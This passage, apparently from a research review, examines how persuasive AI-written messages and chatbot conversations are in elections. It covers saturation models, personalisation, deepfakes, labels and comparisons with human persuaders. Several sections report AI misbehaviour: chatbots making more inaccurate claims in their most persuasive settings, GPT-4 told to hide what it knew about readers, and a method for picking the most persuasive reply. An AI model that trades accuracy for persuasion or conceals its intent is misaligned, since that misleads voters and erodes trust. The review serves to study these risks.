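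The first message closes 1/11 of the gap, or 9.1%. After 90 messages, the next one closes 1/101, or about 1%. If a voter rates a policy at 40 out of 100 and reads a message arguing for 60, the rating shifts by 1.8 points if the message is the first and by 0.2 points if it follows 90 others.

If a voter has already received n messages, a conversation that carries as much information as k messages closes k / (10 + n + k) of the gap. For example, if the voter has received 90 messages and the conversation carries as much information as 20, it closes 20/120 of the gap, or 16.7%.

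| Messages already received | One more message | Conversation worth 20 messages | Same conversation, three quarters already familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 30 | 2.4% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 90 | 1.0% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| 490 | 0.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

Saturation also weakens the conversation, but more slowly. Between the first row and the third, the single message loses 89% of its effect and the conversation loses 75%. Saturation could therefore keep the effect of repetitive content small while still allowing a more informative format to have a larger one. Twenty separate messages would have the same effect as the conversation, but the voter would have to decide to read each one, whereas a conversation needs their attention only once, though for longer.

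The last column shows that a conversation's effect depends on how much of it is new to the voter. If the voter already knows three quarters of what the chatbot offers, the conversation is worth five messages instead of 20, and after 90 messages it closes less than 5% of the gap.

There is some evidence that AI conversations persuade by supplying a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 fact-checkable claims in each ordinary AI conversation, and about 12 when they limited the AI to human speed and message length. The limit reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This fits the model, but the difference is modest, and AI kept most of its advantage with better-informed people. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that claims might work in other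 ways, for example by making a case look strong through sheer number.

#### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that messages are independent, but campaign messages rarely are. If all 90 are copies of one argument, a sensible voter counts them as one message, so a new argument closes 1/12 (8.3%) of the gap instead of 1%. Partial overlap matters nearly as much. When the errors in any two messages have a correlation of ρ, n messages carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 90 messages carry as much information as about two independent ones, so a voter who is tired of hearing about a subject may still know little about it.

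The model assumes that people recognise copies. If they mistake repeats for fresh evidence, volume alone will persuade them, and an operation with a thousand fake accounts will do better than the model implies. AI makes this mistake easier to make because it can reword the same argument many times.

The other main assumption is that all messages are equally credible. Suppose voters give a campaign's message a tenth of the normal weight. Even if they have seen no earlier messages, this one closes only 0.1/10.1 of the gap, or about 1%, the same as a fully trusted message after 90 others. Distrust and saturation can thus produce the same result, but they need different remedies. New information would help with saturated voters, while distrustful voters would discount it too.

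So far, knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to reduce its credibility much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the effect didn't differ significantly whether the label named an AI model, a human expert or nobody. Motive seems to matter more than authorship, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces persuasion. The model may therefore need to give an openly partisan chatbot less weight than one whose purpose is hidden.

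Forgetting also changes the effect of one more message. If a voter receives ten messages a week and each loses half its weight every week, their combined weight never exceeds that of about 20 new messages, however long the campaign lasts. The next message would then close about 3% of the gap instead of 1%, but it would lose half its weight within a week.

Finally, some opinions aren't estimates that more information can improve. A voter's religious opposition to abortion doesn't depend on how safe clinics are, so more facts about safety would not change it.

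### Where there is more room to persuade

If unfamiliar information is what moves people, campaigns should persuade the most voters when the candidate is little known. Broockman and Kalla's results for Biden support this even though he was a former vice-president running for president. Voters know much less about a first-time candidate for a state legislature or a county court. The nine-point effect of flyers in North Carolina's nonpartisan Supreme Court race fits this pattern.

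Local races are also where AI is most likely to add a message that would not otherwise have existed. But a candidate for school board may struggle to reach voters, since those who know little about a race often aren't looking for information about it. The gains may also fade, since television ads have larger immediate effects in contests below the presidency, but those effects decay more quickly and completely.

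Ballot measures lack the party labels that settle most other votes, and in experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots shifted opinion more on a ballot measure than on a presidential race. They increased support for a candidate in the 2024 presidential race by two to three points on a 100-point scale, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. On legalising psychedelic drugs, the subject of a Massachusetts ballot initiative, they moved opinion by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian magazine. The experiments had a similar format, so most of the difference probably comes from the subject and the voters.

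Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, however. Smithsonian magazine also reports shifts of about ten points in candidates' ratings before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, where voters were already getting plenty of messages. Many of these voters may have been less committed to a candidate than Americans were to Harris or Trump.

One more message can also have more effect on new issues and breaking events, because the usual arguments don't exist yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. The 1,514 participants held conspiratorial views about one of these events. Those who talked with a chatbot that tried to reduce their belief held these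 views less strongly afterward than people who discussed an unrelated topic or read a fact sheet. Some analyses, but not all, also found less belief in other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

These experiments show that AI can change minds within days of an event. They had no comparison group with a long-standing conspiracy theory, so they don't show whether new beliefs are easier to change than old ones. People who spread conspiracy theories can also try to persuade others in those first days, and they don't have to wait for the facts.

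Data voids, where no other information is available, are the extreme case. If a starting view weighs as much as one message instead of ten, the first message closes half the gap between that view and the message's position, and three messages close three quarters of it. In this model the order of messages doesn't affect where opinion ends up, so an equal number of accurate messages would later balance the false ones. False messages that arrive early have an advantage because people may act on them, such as by voting or sharing the story, before the correction arrives.

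Simon and Altay doubt that AI content has any special advantage in data voids, but they may underestimate the importance of speed, since AI can fill a void at once while authentic material takes time to gather. But most voids exist because few people care about the subject, which limits how many people can be misled. Voids are dangerous when they suddenly attract an audience, as when a little-known official becomes the centre of a scandal a week before an election. Chatbots that search the web may also repeat whatever they find in a void, so a false page can reach people who never visit it.

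No experiment in this literature measures how much more persuasive an AI message is in a data void than elsewhere. The claim that it is more persuasive there rests on results for little-known candidates and ballot measures, and on the expectation that people update more on a new message when they have less prior information.

### When both sides use AI

The same model roughly shows what happens when rivals adopt AI. Suppose a voter at 50 on a 100-point scale has already received 90 messages. One campaign's chatbot argues for 100 in a conversation worth 20 messages, and the voter moves to 58.3. If the other campaign's chatbot then argues for 0 in an equally informative conversation, the voter returns to 50. The voter has now received the equivalent of 40 more messages and is harder for anyone to move.

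If the second campaign can send only one ordinary message, the voter ends up at 57.9, so the first campaign keeps nearly all of its gain. If the second campaign has a weaker chatbot, worth ten messages, the voter ends up at 53.8. The result therefore depends much more on the gap between the rivals than on how good AI is in general. Access also includes reaching the voter, so two campaigns with identical chatbots still have unequal access if only one can persuade undecided people to start a conversation.

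Researchers don't appear to have tested how rival AI persuaders affect votes. The closest experiments test whether debate between AI systems helps people judge the truth. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. In some sessions, two AI systems argued opposite sides of a factual claim over three rounds, and in others a single AI argued for a randomly chosen side.

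The single AI persuaded many people whether or not it was right. Of the people who were wrong, 75% switched when it argued for the correct answer, and of those who were right, 51% switched when it argued for the wrong one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, whereas with two opposing AIs it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

Competition also reduced persuasion overall. Participants with mainstream views changed their answer in 38% of sessions with one AI and in 24% with two. For sceptics the figures were 35% and 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. In this setting, opposing AIs only partly cancelled each other's effect, and the remaining effect favoured the truth.

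Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found much the same with unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after reading an AI debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A single AI adviser produced no improvement; accuracy was 51.3% before the advice and 48.8% after. The improvement from debate also did not clearly carry over to related questions that the debate had not covered.

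These results are encouraging for public debate, but they depend on conditions that campaigns rarely meet. Every participant in a debate saw both sides, in equal amounts and at the same time. In a campaign, a voter may talk to one side's chatbot for 15 minutes and never open the other's, which is closer to the sessions with one adviser. The questions also had correct answers. When voters disagree about how much to tax or whom to trust, neither side may have the advantage of being correct, and the effects of equally capable AIs might cancel out more completely.

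Cheap access to AI could still narrow the gap between rival campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded opponents, but also that the best systems could go mainly to those with the most money. Even with equal access, both campaigns would depend on the companies that supply their AI, and a supplier could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

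## How persuasive written and personalised AI messages are

A static message has one chance to give its reader new information. AI could improve on what campaigns already send by writing a better message for everyone or a different one for each person. Researchers have tested both ideas mostly in survey experiments, which provide little evidence about how many people the messages would reach or how long their effects would last.

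### AI against human writers

On average, AI has been about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared AI and human persuaders. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is an advantage of half a point, with an interval from about one point worse than humans to about two points better.

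Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation among their 12 results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. None of the three factors they tested, the AI model, the subject and the format (static or conversational), explained the variation by itself, but a regression that included all three explained 82% of it. In that regression, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 standard deviations lower in static messages than in conversations.

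That gap is probably unreliable. The regression estimates six numbers from 12 results, and it implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than the more advanced GPT-4. The studies tested GPT-3 only with static messages and Claude only in conversations, and no model was tested in both formats on the same subject. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the regression may overfit, which means it may reflect chance features of these few studies.

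Seven of the 12 results concern static messages, all written by GPT-4 or older models. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which covers 121 experiments and 53,977 people. The meta-analysis found that AI and human communicators did not differ overall in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, but AI changed people's intentions less. In one-way communication, such as newscasts, AI affected behaviour more than humans did.

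For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns with likely links to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same subjects. Each original made a specific claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. In December 2021, they surveyed 8,221 Americans and found that 24.4% agreed with the claims without reading an article, 47.4% after reading the original propaganda, and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version.

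A propagandist who replaced human writers with GPT-3 would therefore have lost 3.9 percentage points of agreement, while one who had no writers would have gained 19.1. A little human help closed most of the 3.9-point gap. Agreement rose to 45.6% when the researchers discarded two of the 18 articles because they failed to make the intended claim, and to 46.4% when they instead gave GPT-3 better-written instructions and examples. With better instructions and only the best of three articles on each subject, it reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. Luck probably inflates that last figure, because the best articles were chosen using results from the same survey.

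These effects are many times larger than the effect of campaign ads on votes, probably because the claims were new to most respondents and accepting them didn't require anyone to abandon a party.

### Bigger and newer models

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models write more persuasive messages. The study used 24 models and 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. Twenty-two of the models were free to download and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the best then available. The models wrote arguments of about 200 words on ten policy issues, such as assisted suicide and border restrictions. Each participant read one AI argument, one human argument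 or nothing.

A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. In the simplest analysis, each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points. A curve that flattens out fitted the data better. It implies that a model ten times the size assumed for GPT-4 would gain less than one point more, and a model a hundred times that size about 1.25 points. This projection is uncertain, because another curve that fitted only somewhat worse allows a gain of up to five points.

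None of the models significantly outperformed the human messages, which researchers had written for an earlier study and knew to be persuasive. One model with only seven billion parameters was about as persuasive as the two leading ones. The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was whether its messages were readable, kept to the subject and argued for the correct side. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no significant advantage for larger models. The leading models already had perfect scores on this measure, so they could not improve on it.

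Today's leading models differ from those of 2024 in much more than size, and researchers don't appear to have repeated this test with them. A newer model may find better facts, and Broockman and Kalla's results suggest that specific facts make campaign messages more effective, but only a few facts fit into 200 words. Hackenburg and Tappin's team also suggest that larger models may have persuasive abilities that such a short text can't show.

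Training a model to persuade could matter more than making it larger. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that such training made a small model's texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive. The starting point was low, however, because the researchers had previously trained this model on conspiracy websites. In the same experiment, with 835 participants, GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's success in other experiments, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone concludes that training can make static messages much more persuasive than those of good human writers.

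### What personalisation involves

To personalise a message, a campaign needs data about the recipient, such as age and party from a voter file, survey answers, or a guess at their personality from what they like online. It uses the data to choose among finished ads or to have a language model write a new text with arguments, tone or style suited to that person. AI makes the writing almost free, but the message may still be based on inaccurate data.

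The apparent effect of personalisation depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose half of voters are young and half are old, and a campaign has two ads with the following effects on opinion, in points.

| What the campaign shows | Young voters | Old voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A to everyone | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ad B to everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A to the young, B to the old | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
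| B to the young, A to the old | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Targeting gains 4.5 points over showing no ad, 2 points over showing each group the wrong ad, and only half a point over showing everyone Ad A. The half point is the marginal impact of targeting, because the campaign could have shown everyone its best ad without targeting.

Targeting would gain nothing if both groups responded to the ads in the same way. Coppock and colleagues found similar responses across parties, which suggests that the possible gain is often small.

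### Tests of personalised political messages

The most favourable result for personalisation comes from choosing among finished ads. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) first tested video ads for two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, on more than 23,000 people. They used the results to train an algorithm to predict which ad would work best on whom. In a second round of more than 5,000 people, the algorithm's choices were up to 70% more persuasive than the single best ad, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

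Targeting by one trait, such as party, was enough to get this benefit. Adding up to three more traits brought no further gain, so "microtargeting" is a poor name for what worked. The benefit also varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, is quoted in MIT News describing a practical obstacle for political campaigns, which rarely learn whether an ad changed a vote, whereas a shop learns whether its ad led to a sale.

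A language model could in principle avoid the need for large tests by writing a suitable message from a description of the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tried this with GPT-4 and 8,587 participants. Participants reported ten traits, including age, occupation, religion, party and interest in politics. For some participants, GPT-4 received between one and nine of these traits and wrote an argument of about 200 words tailored to that person. It was told not to reveal that it knew anything about them. Other participants received an argument GPT-4 wrote without any personal data, or one tailored to traits they didn't have. The figures show how many points each kind of message moved opinion compared with no message.

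| Issue | Untailored | Tailored | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The overall difference between tailored and untailored messages could be due to chance, but on China and NATO the tailored ones were significantly less persuasive. Giving GPT-4 more traits to tailor to didn't clearly help either. The untailored messages were GPT-4's ordinary attempts, so a campaign that tested several and used the most persuasive one would have provided a stronger comparison.

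Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may work well for nearly everyone, or that GPT-4's messages may have reflected stereotypes instead of what particular groups believe. If stereotypes are the problem, a better model might write more persuasive tailored messages. Errors in the data would still matter, though, because messages tailored to the wrong traits had only half the effect of untailored ones. The participants reported their own traits, while campaigns often have to rely on old records or guesses.

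Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. The main differences in design were that they gave GPT-4 more information about each person, including prior views on the issue, and always had it argue against those views unless the person was neutral. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one about immigration with 1,862 people and the other about political views in school classrooms with 1,819. The persuasive messages generally moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored ones were not clearly better than the generic ones.

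These null results don't rule out a useful gain. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.5 to 2 points or so. If a generic message moves opinion by 3 points, tailoring could add 1.2 points, making it 40% more persuasive, and the study might not have detected it. Hackenburg and Margetts also accept in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that better models or other methods may succeed where theirs did not.

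Evidence from 2026 adds little on whether personalisation changes political opinions. Dalmiere and colleagues personalised every AI text, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of personalisation. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) is more favourable to personalisation, but it concerns replies to harmful posts. Such a reply can address what a person has just written, and the writer can learn far more from that than from the person's age or party.

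### Why clicks and opinions give different answers

Personalisation has looked much more effective in research on advertising. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three field experiments, reaching more than 3.5 million people, that matched ads to how extraverted or open to experience people were. Matched ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

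One reason for the contrast with the political experiments is that they report effects in percentage points rather than as relative changes. If 1% of people click on an ordinary ad, a 40% improvement means that 1.4% click on the matched one. Out of 100,000 people, 400 more click and 98,600 still don't. In a political experiment, the same change would be an effect of 0.4 percentage points, which most survey experiments are too small to detect.

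Clicks also measure attention rather than persuasion, so they belong to take-up in the accounting formula. A lifelong supporter may click on a campaign ad and donate without changing any opinions, while an opponent may read the ad and begin to have doubts without ever clicking. Purchases are better evidence of an effect on behaviour, but buying a product rarely requires people to give up a belief they have defended for years.

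Click tests are also hard to interpret because online platforms decide who sees each ad. An ad that seems more attractive may have received some of its clicks because the algorithm showed it to people who were more likely to click. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which ran 2,000 ads in a field test, therefore presents its estimates as dependent on the platform's optimisation algorithm.

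Studies of AI-written ads often use a third measure, how persuasive people say an ad is. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write ads and political appeals for people with different personalities, moral values and political leanings. Several of the paper's studies compared an ad for one personality with an ad for the opposite one, which is like comparing the third and fourth rows of the targeting example. Matched messages had a significant advantage in 20 of the 33 tests.

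Their last study used a better comparison. The researchers knew the personalities of 297 participants from earlier surveys, and ChatGPT wrote ads to match each person's most distinctive trait. The personalised ad for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than a generic ad, and people were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike trainers, neither difference was significant. The generic ads came from a one-line request, and the researchers didn't try to find the most persuasive one.

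People rated matched political speeches on climate change as more persuasive even when each person saw only one, but in that version of the experiment, matching had no significant effect on how much they would donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also finds small but consistent gains when AI matches political ads to personality. It calculates that tailoring would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000, counting people as persuaded if they score an ad above the midpoint for persuasiveness. People can find an ad persuasive because they already agree with it, so this figure doesn't measure how many votes tailoring would change.

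How AI compares with human writers also depends on the measure. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), which tested ads aimed at people high in openness, participants rated a product almost the same after seeing AI ads (4.14) as after seeing human ads (4.13). When they had to choose among four ads, the two AI ads together received 51% of clicks, but the most popular single ad was written by a human.

### Synthetic video and AI labels

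Deepfakes could have more effect than written arguments because they appear to show something that happened. Experiments support part of this concern. *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which some of the 278 participants saw a fabricated video of a Dutch politician. The video lowered opinions of the politician but not, on average, of the politician's party. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that fabricated scandal videos convinced up to half of a sample of 5,750 Americans, but text headlines and audio recordings of the same invented scandals were just as convincing.

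A deepfake may therefore have little more impact than an ordinary false headline, even when it deceives many people. Both experiments predate today's most realistic video generators, so video could now do better in the comparison. But greater realism can't help much if people already believe the headline.

Labels are a common proposal for limiting the influence of AI content, but whether they work seems to depend on the type of content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found that telling readers AI wrote a policy argument made little difference to how persuasive it was. Matz and colleagues found the same with phone ads, even when they also told people that AI had tailored the ads to different personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found in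 three studies that political ads matched to people's personalities still had a persuasive advantage when pop-ups warned about the targeting.

Labels have more effect when they cast doubt on evidence. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11. An AI-generated picture of a politician taking a bribe is not evidence of the bribe, whereas readers can judge an argument about taxes without knowing who wrote it.

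Health advice may fall in between, because readers often have to trust the source. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

### What AI authorship adds for a competent campaign

A campaign with good writers probably persuades each reader almost no more by having AI write its static messages. The best available estimate is a gain of half a point on a 100-point scale, and the true effect could easily be zero or slightly negative. Choosing different ads for different groups can add more, but the clearest evidence for that comes from testing finished ads on thousands of people, which campaigns can do without a language model.

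Even if AI made an ad 50% more persuasive, the ad would win only seven or eight more votes per 100,000 viewers, given the tiny field effect that Hewitt and colleagues estimated. The main uncertainty is whether newer models, or models trained to persuade, can do much better than the ones in these experiments.

Groups without competent writers stand to gain more, because they might otherwise send a poor message or none. AI can also help experienced propagandists produce more. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed disinformation site, found that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

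## How persuasive conversations with AI are

AI adds little to the static messages of a campaign that already has good writers. But a chatbot can answer a reader's objections and raise new arguments as long as the reader keeps replying. In survey experiments, these conversations have usually changed opinions more than a text or an advertisement did.

Much of the evidence comes from three survey experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and instructed 19 language models to argue for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

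### From one message to a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. A campaign that already sends AI-written messages would therefore move opinion about 50% more per engaged person by switching to conversations. Some of this gain may not come from interaction, because a nine-minute conversation also contains far more material than a 200-word message.

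Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages in their 2024 experiments on immigration and school classrooms. The experiments could have detected a gain of about two points, so small samples can't fully explain this result. Americans were already arguing fiercely about both subjects, so perhaps a longer exchange had less to add.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

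The levers in the study's title are the choices that make a chatbot more or less persuasive. For each lever, the table shows the effect on opinion without the change and the estimated gain from making it, both in points.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
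| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projection) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the difference between them most likely comes from post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text. A developer could therefore make a chatbot much more persuasive, possibly without intending to, by changing how it answers ordinary questions.

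A second model chooses the chatbot's replies automatically. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies and sends the one with the highest score. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A person or group with modest equipment, or one that the large AI companies refuse to serve, could use this method to build a chatbot that persuades competently.

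Personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the effect. The experiments were large enough to detect this small gain, which most tests of static messages would have missed. The models could draw on participants' starting opinions and the reasons they gave for them, which is more than a campaign can learn from a voter file.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personalisation would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

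### Conversations with voters before elections

People usually change their minds about a policy more easily than about a candidate. Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and were randomly assigned a chatbot that promoted one of the two, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the person's views. Participants knew it would try to persuade them.

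The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Voters who talked with a chatbot for the opposing candidate moved towards that candidate by at most about four points out of 100 on average, while a chatbot for their own candidate had little effect. The shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland were also among opposition voters, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. The comparable American figure is therefore four points, rather than the two-to-three-point average for all voters.

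Particle News also reports that the pro-Harris chatbot was about four times as effective as typical campaign ads. That ratio uses ads from earlier experiments, which had different participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out this weakness in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they tested chatbots and a human-made video ad in the same survey, on whether immigrants living in the country illegally should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. The 30-to-60-second ad raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved 13.6% of people, compared with an estimated 5.9% for an ad from an earlier study.

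A campaign that already shows people the immigration ad would gain 6.8 points per engaged person by using the chatbot instead, a third of the chatbot's full effect. But the conversation takes longer. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, which take most people about two and a half minutes to read, and participants also had to type replies. The ad was probably more persuasive per minute of attention. A campaign couldn't expect to triple the effect by showing the ad three times, but the comparison matters for voters who can spare one minute and not five.

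### AI against expert humans

A campaign could also hire people to hold the conversations. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were typing to a person or an AI. Three of the experiments covered ten UK policy positions, and the table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion compared with a non-political chat.

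| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation in total | 9.7 |
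| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the best persuader in each group except the ordinary survey workers won £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the positions they expected to argue best. Even so, no individual human's estimated effect was reliably above the AI's average.

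AI led not only the debaters but also the canvassers, by 5.9 points, and the ordinary survey workers, by 8.2 points. The survey workers are probably the closest match for a campaign's volunteers.

#### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving the returning debaters a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. It showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their effect rose by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

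In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its effect was almost identical to that of the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The experiments may exaggerate the human disadvantage, because the chat software stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker who texts voters can prepare paragraphs in advance, and can have AI draft them. But a worker who used AI drafts would be sending the AI's arguments, so the result is better evidence about the value of human debating skill than about what campaigns could achieve with humans and AI together.

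### Many facts, delivered quickly

AI probably leads because it can produce many relevant facts quickly. In the levers study, instructions to use facts and evidence were more effective than seven alternatives, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained.

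The experiments with debaters and canvassers support the same conclusion. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much.

However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made fewer than five on average. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose their facts well or something else about talking to them was persuasive.

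A more serious difficulty is that Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the same fact-and-evidence instruction used in the levers study. In their second experiment, in November 2025, the instruction cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3, though that increase could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the instruction in August. Perhaps newer models already use about as many facts as people can take in, and asking for more makes their replies read like lectures.

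Chen and colleagues had an AI rate 4,790 of the conversations and found that heavier use of sources and numbers was not associated with persuasion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as phoning a representative, had the strongest positive association, and rebutting the participant had the strongest negative one. These patterns are weak evidence about causes, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative to someone it is already persuading, and to keep rebutting someone it isn't.

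If a long list of facts persuades people by making a case look strong rather than by telling them something new, conversations with AI may persuade well-informed voters more than the belief-updating model implies.

### Accuracy and arguing for falsehoods

AI models make many inaccurate claims in persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims in the levers study and found that 81% were accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive conditions. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

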